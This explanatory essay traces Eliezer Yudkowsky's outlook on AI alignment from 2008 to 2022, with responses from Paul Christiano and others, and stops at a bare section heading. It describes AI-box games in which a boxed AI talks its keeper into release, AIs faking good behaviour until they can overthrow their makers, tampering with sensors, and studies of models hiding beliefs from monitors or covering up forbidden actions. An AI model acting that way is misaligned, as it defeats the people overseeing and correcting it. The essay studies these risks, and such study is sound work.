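# From "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" to "Death with Dignity": Yudkowsky's Outlook on AI Alignment, 2008 to 2022

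## The 2008 essay: effort on a problem that looks impossible

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, known mainly for warning that a machine much smarter than people could wipe them out. He has worked on preventing this since the early 2000s, and his public statements about the work have become much more pessimistic. In October 2008 he told readers to attack problems that look impossible, including building safe AI, with the full intention of solving them. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should aim to "die with dignity". He may have been retracting his earlier advice, or he may have been applying the same rules to worse evidence.

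Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By MIRI's own account, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see that getting such an AI to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. In 2008 he called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an advanced AI that is safe and beneficial. The field now uses the term alignment for the problem of making a powerful AI reliably do what its makers intend, at a minimum without killing everyone. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a MIRI staff member recalled that the institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November.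 The same person credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with suggesting the word, but Russell denied having coined it when another participant asked him.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about reasoning. The forum LessWrong split off from it the next year. *Rationality* is an edited collection of his posts from 2006 to 2009. On 8 October 2008 he published *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, which builds on *Trying to Try*, *On Doing the Impossible* and *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, all posted earlier that month.

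### Four levels of effort

Yudkowsky starts the 8 October essay by ranking kinds of effort. The lowest is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", which is the habit of doing better than your past failures rather than merely confessing them. The next is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort, made as if your life depended on it. What he calls an extraordinary effort ranks higher still, and means trying things nobody trained you to do and accepting the risks of leaving the usual system.

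*Make an Extraordinary Effort* illustrates the difference between a desperate effort and an extraordinary one with an example about lifting. Almost anyone can lift more than usual by straining for thirty seconds, but straining won't lift a truck. For that, you need an idea you didn't learn in school. Trying such an idea is also more dangerous than straining, because a bad one may blow up the truck and the people nearby, whereas straining may tear a muscle.

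The fourth level is for problems where even this seems hopeless, and its only instruction is the essay's title. Yudkowsky uses a game he had played several times to explain how doing the impossible differs from trying harder still.

### The AI-box games

People kept suggesting to Yudkowsky that researchers could build a powerful AI and keep it sealed inside a computer, able only to exchange text with its keepers. He answered that the AI would talk its way out, and they replied that they could not imagine any words that would make them let it out. So he offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the Gatekeeper, could resolve beforehand, as firmly as they liked, to keep him in. If they had not let him out by the end, he paid them.

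The first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, had a stake of $10. The second, against David McFadzean that July, had a stake of $20. Yudkowsky won both. The players had agreed on only two rules in advance, secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game:

- The person playing the AI may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The fictional AI may promise whatever it likes.
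- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing the words does not.
- The Gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may resist by any means, including plain refusal and dropping out of character.
- Neither player ever reveals anything except the result, unless both consent.

He added that he had followed the AI player's side of these rules in both games and wished he had thought of the Gatekeeper's side earlier.

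Strangers then offered him much larger stakes, up to thousands of dollars. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. His overall record was three wins and two losses. He has never disclosed how he won, except to hint that there was no special trick and he "just did it the hard way".

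The games are weak evidence about whether a box would hold a real AI, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". He played the AI in all five, and there are no public transcripts. The first two Gatekeepers had said that nothing could persuade them, whereas the later three struck him as merely curious and had far more money at stake. Outsiders can't tell whether the two losses were due to the money, the people or luck.

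In the essay, though, Yudkowsky uses the game to compare levels of effort, asking the reader to imagine having to win it. Steady improvement means playing again and doing better next time, but this may take very long, and sometimes even one failure is too many. A desperate effort means trying harder with the approaches you already have, but the game looks impossible because none of them leads out of the box. Someone making an extraordinary effort brainstorms for five minutes and can truthfully say they left their comfort zone, but none of their wild ideas is good enough. All of these players may have met their own standards while remaining in the box, whereas the fourth level requires getting out.

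### What "impossible" means

None of this would make sense if the problem really had no solution. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky separates two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that somebody has proved from stated axioms that a thing cannot be done, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". He admits that all his own past uses were of the second kind. A perpetual motion machine is a poor problem to practise on, because we understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them makes one. When people are confused about a whole subject, they find no solutions whether or not any exist, and they can't tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears.

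His evidence is his own career. In 1998 he told Brian Atkins that his plan for a self-improving AI would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could make a start, and the institute grew out of that idea, though he says the strategy was "entirely wrong". He at first left Friendly AI out of his plans because he thought it was obviously impossible. Later he came to see it as merely extremely difficult and took it on. Looking back, he judged that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem he met in AI.

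That is one person's impression of problems that were still unsolved when he wrote. Yudkowsky also concedes that the total task grew over the same years, because each problem that stopped looking impossible was added to the list of things to do. The history suggests only that a newcomer's feeling that something can't be done is poor evidence that it can't. It doesn't show that long study usually ends in a solution. Even to hope for progress, he says, a person needs enough native ability and has to avoid blind alleys or get back out of them.

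### Every reason for failure, and the intent to win

Yudkowsky's central demand in the essay is that you keep in full view all the reasons you can't succeed, and intend to succeed anyway. He calls the result an "awful tension", and most of his advice concerns the ways people escape it.

Some people avoid a problem that looks impossible by forgetting why it is hard and taking the first solution that comes to mind. Outsiders did this when they guessed how Yudkowsky had won the AI-box games, suggesting tactics that a Gatekeeper could have refused. Remembering the difficulty guards against this. It can also help solve the problem, because in his experience someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to an answer.

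Others avoid the difficulty by having faith that they will succeed. Yudkowsky does not tell people to expect success, and he rules out raising an honest estimate of their chances by even "one iota". Talking yourself into confidence does not make the problem easier, and it may even make you try less hard if you come to trust that the universe is fair and will let you win.

The escape Yudkowsky discusses most is "I'll do my best". His argument comes from *Trying to Try*, which concludes, "Don't try your best. Win, or fail. There is no best." A person who says "I'm going to flip that switch" means that they will make the plan most likely to flip it and carry it out, though everyone knows the plan might fail. If they set out to *try* to flip it, their goal becomes having a plan that might work. These goals would be equivalent for an ideal planner, but they differ for people because it is much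 easier to convince yourself that you have maximised your chances than that you have won. Someone who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch and correctly say that they used all available resources.

For the same reason, he warns about people who expect to fail. If you believe that you will lose, he writes, "you won't hold yourself to a high enough standard". You will search for a while, find that no idea works, and say "Oh well". When AI researchers told him that Friendly AI was impossible, he was fairly sure that they had not tried at all. He thought that even five minutes of dutiful effort would have produced nothing, because their aim would have been to defend themselves.

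### No odds on Friendly AI

People also asked Yudkowsky how likely humanity was to survive, and how likely he or anyone else was to build a Friendly AI, but he declined to say. He wrote that the chance was not zero, because he could see that the problem was not truly impossible, though it might still be beyond human ability or his own. He had solved some problems that once looked impossible, but this one was harder than any of them, and he planned to work on it for longer. He felt only that the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on things nobody yet knew about, which made any figure "wildly unstable".

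A few lines later he states "clearly and forthrightly" that building a Friendly AI is impossible, and adds that readers should by now see why this is no cause for panic. He again means that no route to a solution is visible. He also uses the statement to screen proposals. When somebody proposed a box, or a community of untrustworthy AIs that would be safe as a whole, he took the ease of the proposal as a sign that the person had not understood the problem. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't refute any particular proposal, as he acknowledges when he remarks that explaining the flaws of each would be a long story.

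### Can anyone intend what they expect to fail at?

Yudkowsky bases his claim that expecting failure lowers the standard on what he has seen in himself and others, not on experiments. Philosophers have debated for decades whether you can intend to do something without believing that you will, and some would say that he asks for something incoherent. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend an action is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that you will do it. On that view, nobody can fully intend to build a Friendly AI without expecting that they will. In the usual counterexample, from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He surely intends to make ten, even though he isn't confident that the tenth is legible.

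Davidson's case seems enough to show that someone can intend to do something while doubting they will succeed, but it gives less support to the idea that they can intend it against very long odds. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, few philosophers would say that someone with a one-in-a-million chance in today's lottery intends to win it, however much they want to. Yudkowsky's ticket buyer, his model of a person who only tries, fits this well. But the odds may not be the only reason the buyer doesn't intend to win. The buyer has nothing left to do after buying the ticket, while a researcher can drop a failing approach and look for another. As long as the researcher can do that, they can still act on an intention to succeed.

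Weakening the aim to "trying" seems to change what a person is committed to. In the 3:16am interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić calls a promise to try "a non-starter" and gives the example of promising someone you love that you will try to be faithful. The parallel with *Trying to Try* is close but imperfect, because fidelity is up to the person who promises it, while no one researcher controls whether a Friendly AI can be built in time.

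Yudkowsky's own record doesn't settle the matter. The box games don't test it, because he says winning them never seemed impossible to him. He also admits in *On Doing the Impossible* that if he had seen the whole mountain at the start, he "probably would have burst into flames", so he began his career knowing few of the reasons he might fail.

He is more persuasive on a narrower point. People often told him that work on Friendly AI was futile because profit-seeking corporations or the military would build the first AIs. He answers in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that if he believed this, he would not shrug and walk away, because it describes the default outcome, which is what he would need to change. A person can be very gloomy about where events are heading and still intend to change them. The difficulty arises when they expect to fail even after taking their own best work into account.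 Someone who honestly puts the chance of that failure at 95% believes, in the ordinary sense, that they will fail, yet Yudkowsky forbids them to overstate their chances or lower their aim. He avoided this problem in 2008 by having no settled estimate, and he did not say what a person who has one should do. His 2022 advice to aim at dignity addresses that situation.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that such efforts can fail. Losing two AI-box games had "wrecked" him for that day and the next, and he wanted this kind of effort kept for very special occasions. He thought most people should stick to the possible, since even the exceptionally talented get only a chance to try and must stake years of their lives on it. He answered the slogan "never give up" with "Don't be ridiculous". He called "learning when to lose hope" an "important skill in life", but gave no test for knowing when to do so.

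## "Death with Dignity": what the April 2022 post recommends

In 2008 Yudkowsky declined to estimate humanity's chances, but by 2022 he put them close to zero. On 1 April that year he posted on LessWrong that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since he considered survival unattainable, he told readers to help humanity die "with slightly more dignity".

The post opens with the people working on alignment. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI had failed to solve the problem and "at least knows that it didn't". He expected the complicated schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to get nowhere before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah was working on transparency, or reading what goes on inside a neural network. Yudkowsky thought this would at best yield a speculative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its operators.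 Nobody would be able to tell the company's managers what to do about the warning, and they would press on because it might be wrong and competitors were close behind.

Yudkowsky asserts this forecast more than he argues for it, and most of his technical reasons appear in a list he published that June. Most of the April post is about how to keep working if you believe the forecast. He thinks motivation is the problem, because a project that doubles humanity's chances takes them "from 0% to 0%", and few people will work hard for that. So he suggests a goal they can reach, which is to die with more dignity. If Olah had never existed, probably nobody would even have tried to read an AI's intentions, and Yudkowsky thinks it more dignified to die having tried. He defends MIRI's work in the same way, arguing that without it people would have died wondering whether one serious attempt would have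 been enough.

An imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous", the same words he used in 2008 to dismiss the slogan "never give up". He defines dignity by the likelihood of survival, and giving up would not make survival more likely.

### Dignity as log odds

The unit of dignity, he writes, is humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. For a chance *p*, the log odds in bits are log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. What one bit does to the chance itself depends on where you start:

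| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against log odds. Yudkowsky calls this the logistic success curve, and it is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. He places humanity at the bottom left, where even a lot of work barely changes the percentage. His "0%" can't be literal, because no finite gain in log odds could raise a chance of exactly zero.

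The first row gets as much credit as the fourth because bits add up. From a starting point of 0.1%, nine bits raise the chance of survival to about 34%, and a tenth raises it to just over 50%. The tenth adds nearly 17 percentage points only because the other nine came first. Yudkowsky agrees that enough bits would mean survival, but tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to add a few bits, further bad news to make the situation look worse, and then everyone to die.

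Christiano disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its empirical claims, but he liked this measure because it lets optimists and pessimists agree about the value of a piece of work. He imagined a great research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, Christiano's gain is ten times Yudkowsky's, but in log odds the gains are about 1.2 bits and 1.0 bit. A commenter compared this to learning one digit of a combination lock, which multiplies your chance of guessing the whole combination by ten, however many dials are left.

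The measure goes wrong when an option is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and one project would raise it to 0.2% for certain. A riskier project has an even chance of raising it to 0.5% or cutting it to 0.01%. The gamble gives an average chance of 0.255%, so anyone who only wants humanity to survive should take it. In bits, though, the good result is worth about +2.3 and the bad one about −3.3, so the gamble averages about −0.5, compared with +1 for the safer project. Log odds rank the projects in the same order as the chance of survival only if you average the chances before converting to bits, which gives the gamble about +1.35.

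One reader raised this problem in a comment under the post and concluded that a person who maximised their average bits would sometimes prefer not to know the truth, because learning it can spread an estimate out just as a gamble does. That preference would conflict with the post's advice to face reality.

Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to betting. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should stake only a fraction of their money each time, and should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all of it and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. He wrote that over the long term you play for the absolute probability, and that dignity is a short-term guide while you are still at the bottom of the curve. The reply works if enough bits will be added later. If other people were going to add eight more bits whichever project you chose, the safe project would end at about 34% and the gamble at an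 average of about 29%. With only six more bits to come, the gamble still has the higher average. Yudkowsky forecast "a few more bits", so on his own numbers the reader should compare the projects by their average probability of success.

### Against pretending, lying and desperate measures

In much of the rest of the post, Yudkowsky argues with people who would react to the forecast by leaving what he calls the mainline, the course of events they actually think most likely. One questioner has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, and asks why not act as though it will work, since everyone dies anyway if it can't.

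Yudkowsky objects that a scheme built on a false assumption can do harm in the worlds where it fails. If it made no difference there, it would be sound decision theory. He thinks the worlds that survive mostly do so through what he elsewhere calls a miracle, an event that shows his model was wrong in a way that helps. People in those worlds can use the surprise because they kept working on the problem as it really looked, and so still have the resources and the sanity to do so. The scheme uses up those resources and bets on one particular miracle, which is much less likely than at least one miracle happening. He doesn't expect any, because when engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they feared and seldom flies perfectly on half the fuel.

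He adds that people rarely stop at one comfortable assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away too. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one in ten thousand chance of being the real one. He writes that if the argument allowed such an assumption at all, you would get to make "exactly one of them, ever".

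Yudkowsky judges plans even more harshly, because he thinks hidden problems wreck projects in alignment even more than in rocketry or computer security. He says a plan that seems certain to work in theory, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He offers no data for these figures. They make some sense as a correction for optimism, since the 40% estimate doesn't allow for surprises, but less as a reason to reject work on one part of a larger solution, which can be useful even if it could never save the world alone.

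Another questioner suggests lying, either to keep everyone calm or to raise money by exaggerating how much hope there is. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what good people say, and they can no longer coordinate. If some real hope appeared, the people who found it would need others to believe them at once. "Why should they believe anything you say?" he asks. He also opposes wailing in the streets, because people would then associate the truth about AI with those who can't control themselves.

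He treats breaking ethical rules as another scheme that only seems to work, and writes that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who reason about consequences will think, unprompted, of the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and what happens if everyone does the same. Others count only the money that reaches the poor, and he tells them to stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

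One commenter answered that outcomes are what count, and that people should break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds of survival. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway. He thought such acts would mainly hurt the reputations of people trying to prepare for a miracle. The disagreement is largely a factual one about whether such acts would help. Yudkowsky calls himself only "relatively" safe to be around, and says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, but he is confident that no such act exists. A reader who accepts his odds but lacks that confidence has less reason to reject the commenter's argument, though they would still have to explain how the act could help once other people found out about it.

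### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, which let readers treat it as a joke. At the end, a questioner asks whether it is one. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might have to say if things ever got that desperate. When the questioner asks how to choose between believing the post is a joke and believing it is serious, he answers that you decide by working out what is true.

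Many readers were unsure what to make of this, so a colleague at MIRI posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's executive director at the time, had read and endorsed. According to the clarification, the only jokes were the title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer, which half pretends that the rest of the post is a joke. The very low odds were Yudkowsky's honest view, though "0%" was his usual loose way of talking, and he was serious in recommending the attitude.

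The same comment corrects some rumours about MIRI. The institute had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's odds or his way of motivating himself. A plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, did think success very unlikely. The researchers' views varied. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers can't represent an institute, but they show that near-certainty of doom was not a MIRI doctrine. Deep pessimism was not new at MIRI either. The comment cites a newspaper's 2014 paraphrase of Soares, which gave only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10% for a time and then fell again.

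A reader objected that the last answer was a lie, since anyone who took it at face value would be misled about what Yudkowsky believed. Others replied that a false statement isn't a lie when everyone can tell it's false. But some readers evidently couldn't tell, since a clarification was needed.

### Does the framing help people work?

The most prominent early objection came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who argued that, whatever the odds, helping humanity die with dignity was, "on an emotional level", "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and thought the post would push people into useless gloom. They also thought the post's attitude was the opposite of the one in the community's fiction, including Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

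Another commenter, Vaniver, replied with the example of someone who decides when young to build a time machine. As evidence mounts that it won't work, they refuse to lower their ambitions because so much is at stake, though they might have invented a flying car instead. The example is a good argument for being honest about the odds and choosing projects accordingly. It doesn't fully answer AI_WAIFU's complaint, which was about what motivates a person to work once they know the odds.

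Jeffrey Ladish made that complaint more carefully in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thinks his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and objects only to the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game. A good player knows that most draws lose, identifies the outs, and plays so as to win if one comes. Ladish adds that people who see no outs in real life should spend their time looking for some.

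The replies to Ladish focus on that last step. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Because doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, a few such people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed that this was a concern but thought that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly. He was more worried about people not looking for good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation, though Ladish couldn't tell how common this was.

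That thread also contains a practical argument for the word "dignity". If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, asking which is likelier to work doesn't help you choose, but you may still see which is more dignified. Similarly, a programmer who can't find the bugs can at least tidy the code. This depends on having a sense of dignity that matches what improves the chance of survival, so people who take the word to mean keeping up appearances would choose badly.

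A short defence, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, treats the whole post as a psychological device. People who think they can't succeed often do nothing, and they can prevent this in three ways. They can change their psychology, which is hard. They can decide there is hope, but a false belief distorts related beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Or they can change their goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival, which does less damage to their judgement.

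The piece likens this last option to "trying to try", an awkward comparison for a defender of Yudkowsky, who warned in 2008 that people who aim to try are too easily satisfied. His definition of dignity guards against some of this, because it counts only real changes in the odds, not effort alone. But nobody can observe a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, so people can convince themselves they have earned a bit of dignity, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket can convince themselves they did all they could.

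Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought people might lose their motivation if they thought in terms of dignity, or lose sight of reality if they rejected the idea. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's to everyone working on alignment.

Readers' own reports give him some support. One wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on living with the idea of doom. Another said that they couldn't face such a message without feeling terrible, and were going out to drink. But several said that it had moved them to act, because they had assumed that experts had the problem under control. One of them planned to spend four days that month finding out whether they could make any progress on alignment, and expected it to remain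 a hobby. These comments come from people who chose to write, most of them soon after reading, so they can't show which reaction was more common or how long it lasted.

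## "A List of Lethalities": why alignment was judged out of reach

Yudkowsky followed the April post with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022, which gives his technical reasons for judging alignment out of reach. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do at least the full range of intellectual work that people do. He calls the list poorly organised, and many of its 43 points restate or support one another. His conclusion rests on about six claims, most of which other alignment researchers dispute at least in part.

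### Solvable in principle, but not in time

Yudkowsky thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. He does not say that alignment is impossible in principle, or even that it is beyond ordinary human science given a century and unlimited retries.

The textbook would contain simple ideas that work reliably. Yudkowsky gives an example from neural networks, whose units each apply a small function to their input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, which works much better. It is extremely simple, returning its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, but the field still took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects humanity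 to face its first dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids. He had called Friendly AI impossible in 2008 because he could see no route to a solution. In 2022 he thinks people could find one eventually, but not before they need it.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that does the necessary job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that slightly more effort would then bring the chance under 5%. He doesn't argue for that last step, but it helps explain his extreme odds, because it leaves little room for outcomes between alignment mostly working and failing completely.

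### One fatal try

In point 3, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates an AI so powerful that a failure of alignment would kill everyone. Such an AI might be able to design molecular machines and either have permission to build them or get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble them. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from this failure. Yudkowsky also thinks there is a deadline, because other developers would soon reach the same capability.

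Paul Christiano replied that month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that researchers can't learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejects that claim, noting that researchers can already study toy models of alignment failures, for instance. He worries more that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one.

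In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Yudkowsky is furious that people keep attributing this claim to him. He agrees that earlier systems teach us something, but doubts that they teach us enough. NASA built the Mars Observer probe with experience from earlier missions and an excellent grasp of the physics, but lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted.

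His other spacecraft example, the Viking 1 lander, shows that a mechanism for correcting mistakes can itself break. Engineers could correct some faults after the lander reached Mars by sending software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test and reality is much wider for AI, partly because a system that can't overpower its makers has a reason to behave well. Its good behavior in tests therefore doesn't show that it could be trusted with much more power.

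One commenter on the essay pointed out that this leaves a disagreement about how much of the earlier learning carries over, which the example of space probes can't settle. Yudkowsky says NASA's methods succeed more often than not, so having only one try doesn't by itself bring the chance of success close to zero. He reaches a near-zero chance by adding that AI developers understand their systems about as well as alchemists understood their chemicals.

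### An act that stops everyone else

Yudkowsky argues that if a careful developer avoids the critical try by building only weak AI, a careless competitor could still destroy the world a few months later. He therefore thinks one of the first groups with a powerful AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.

His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the job would take. He thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything comparable. He also thinks people couldn't check the AI's plan before it acted, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be too weak for the task.

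Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. A company able to destroy every GPU could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He also thinks that in nearly every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it, so people could use alignment ideas they would never have had.

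Much depends on whether AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and there is now some direct evidence on this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours to develop their own methods, did worse.

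This supports Christiano's view that AI would start to help early. But the agents had a score to improve, and much alignment research has none. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". Yudkowsky's concern about checking an AI's proposals applies mainly to research without a score.

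### From safe training to dangerous use

Developers have to train a powerful AI where failure is survivable, because they can't teach it to be safe by letting it kill people and marking that as a mistake. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where failure would be fatal. Researchers call this change a distributional shift, meaning that the system meets situations unlike those in its training.

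In points 10 to 15, Yudkowsky argues that some problems will first appear after this shift. For example, an AI doesn't have the option of overthrowing its makers until it could succeed. He expects that training against this behaviour in a toy setting would produce patches that later break. He also expects abilities to jump suddenly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

Yudkowsky argues that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception once their technology had taken them far from the conditions they evolved in. Their abilities carried over to the new conditions well enough to get them to the Moon. He explains the difference by saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, so training corrects them, but nothing similar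 corrects a goal that happens to have produced the right behaviour so far.

Christiano agrees that an AI learns how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he sees no need for a single big leap, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things, so slightly weaker ones would already have shown similar abilities.

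He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect this to work across the present range of human behaviour. It might keep working far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky supposes that AIs will start faking good behaviour after about half of the alignment problems have appeared. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. This works only if researchers have enough time between one problem and the next, which they would not have if AI abilities jumped suddenly.

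Experiments on Anthropic's models have given mixed results. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

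So some kinds of training carry over much better than others, and researchers can find out which by experiment. None of this tests what happens when an AI could actually take over. Another Anthropic researcher, evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists how much people can infer about later AIs from the niceness of current ones among the main disagreements between his guests Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

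### Goals nobody can set or check

Continuous training would also be safer if developers could tell what goal an AI had. They train a network to do well on a loss function, a formula that scores its outputs. In points 16 to 19, Yudkowsky argues that a good score doesn't show that the AI's goal is what the formula measures, just as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes but few people live mainly to do that. The scores also depend on what humans or sensors report, and a powerful AI could get perfect reports by deceiving the humans or taking control of the sensors. A webcam image can't guarantee that the world outside its view is safe. He knew of no general way to put a chosen goal into a network, or to check which goal was there.

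Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky less here than elsewhere. Christiano thinks there is probably no reward that he would want an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it could. He also thinks AIs with very different motives could all learn to score well, because doing so protects their influence. He complains that Yudkowsky objects to one version of a technique and then dismisses research on the technique, although later researchers could choose a better version. He thinks Yudkowsky is especially unreasonable about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, because Yudkowsky knows little about the current state of the field.

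Interpretability has advanced since then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe a model's internal state in words. A second copy then tried to reconstruct the state from the description. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

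Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could verify inner properties like this in any general way now looks too strong. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Reading one belief is much easier than establishing what an AI ultimately wants, and setting what it wants is harder still. Yudkowsky also warned that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

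Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, but this method is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

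### Two routes to a safe AI

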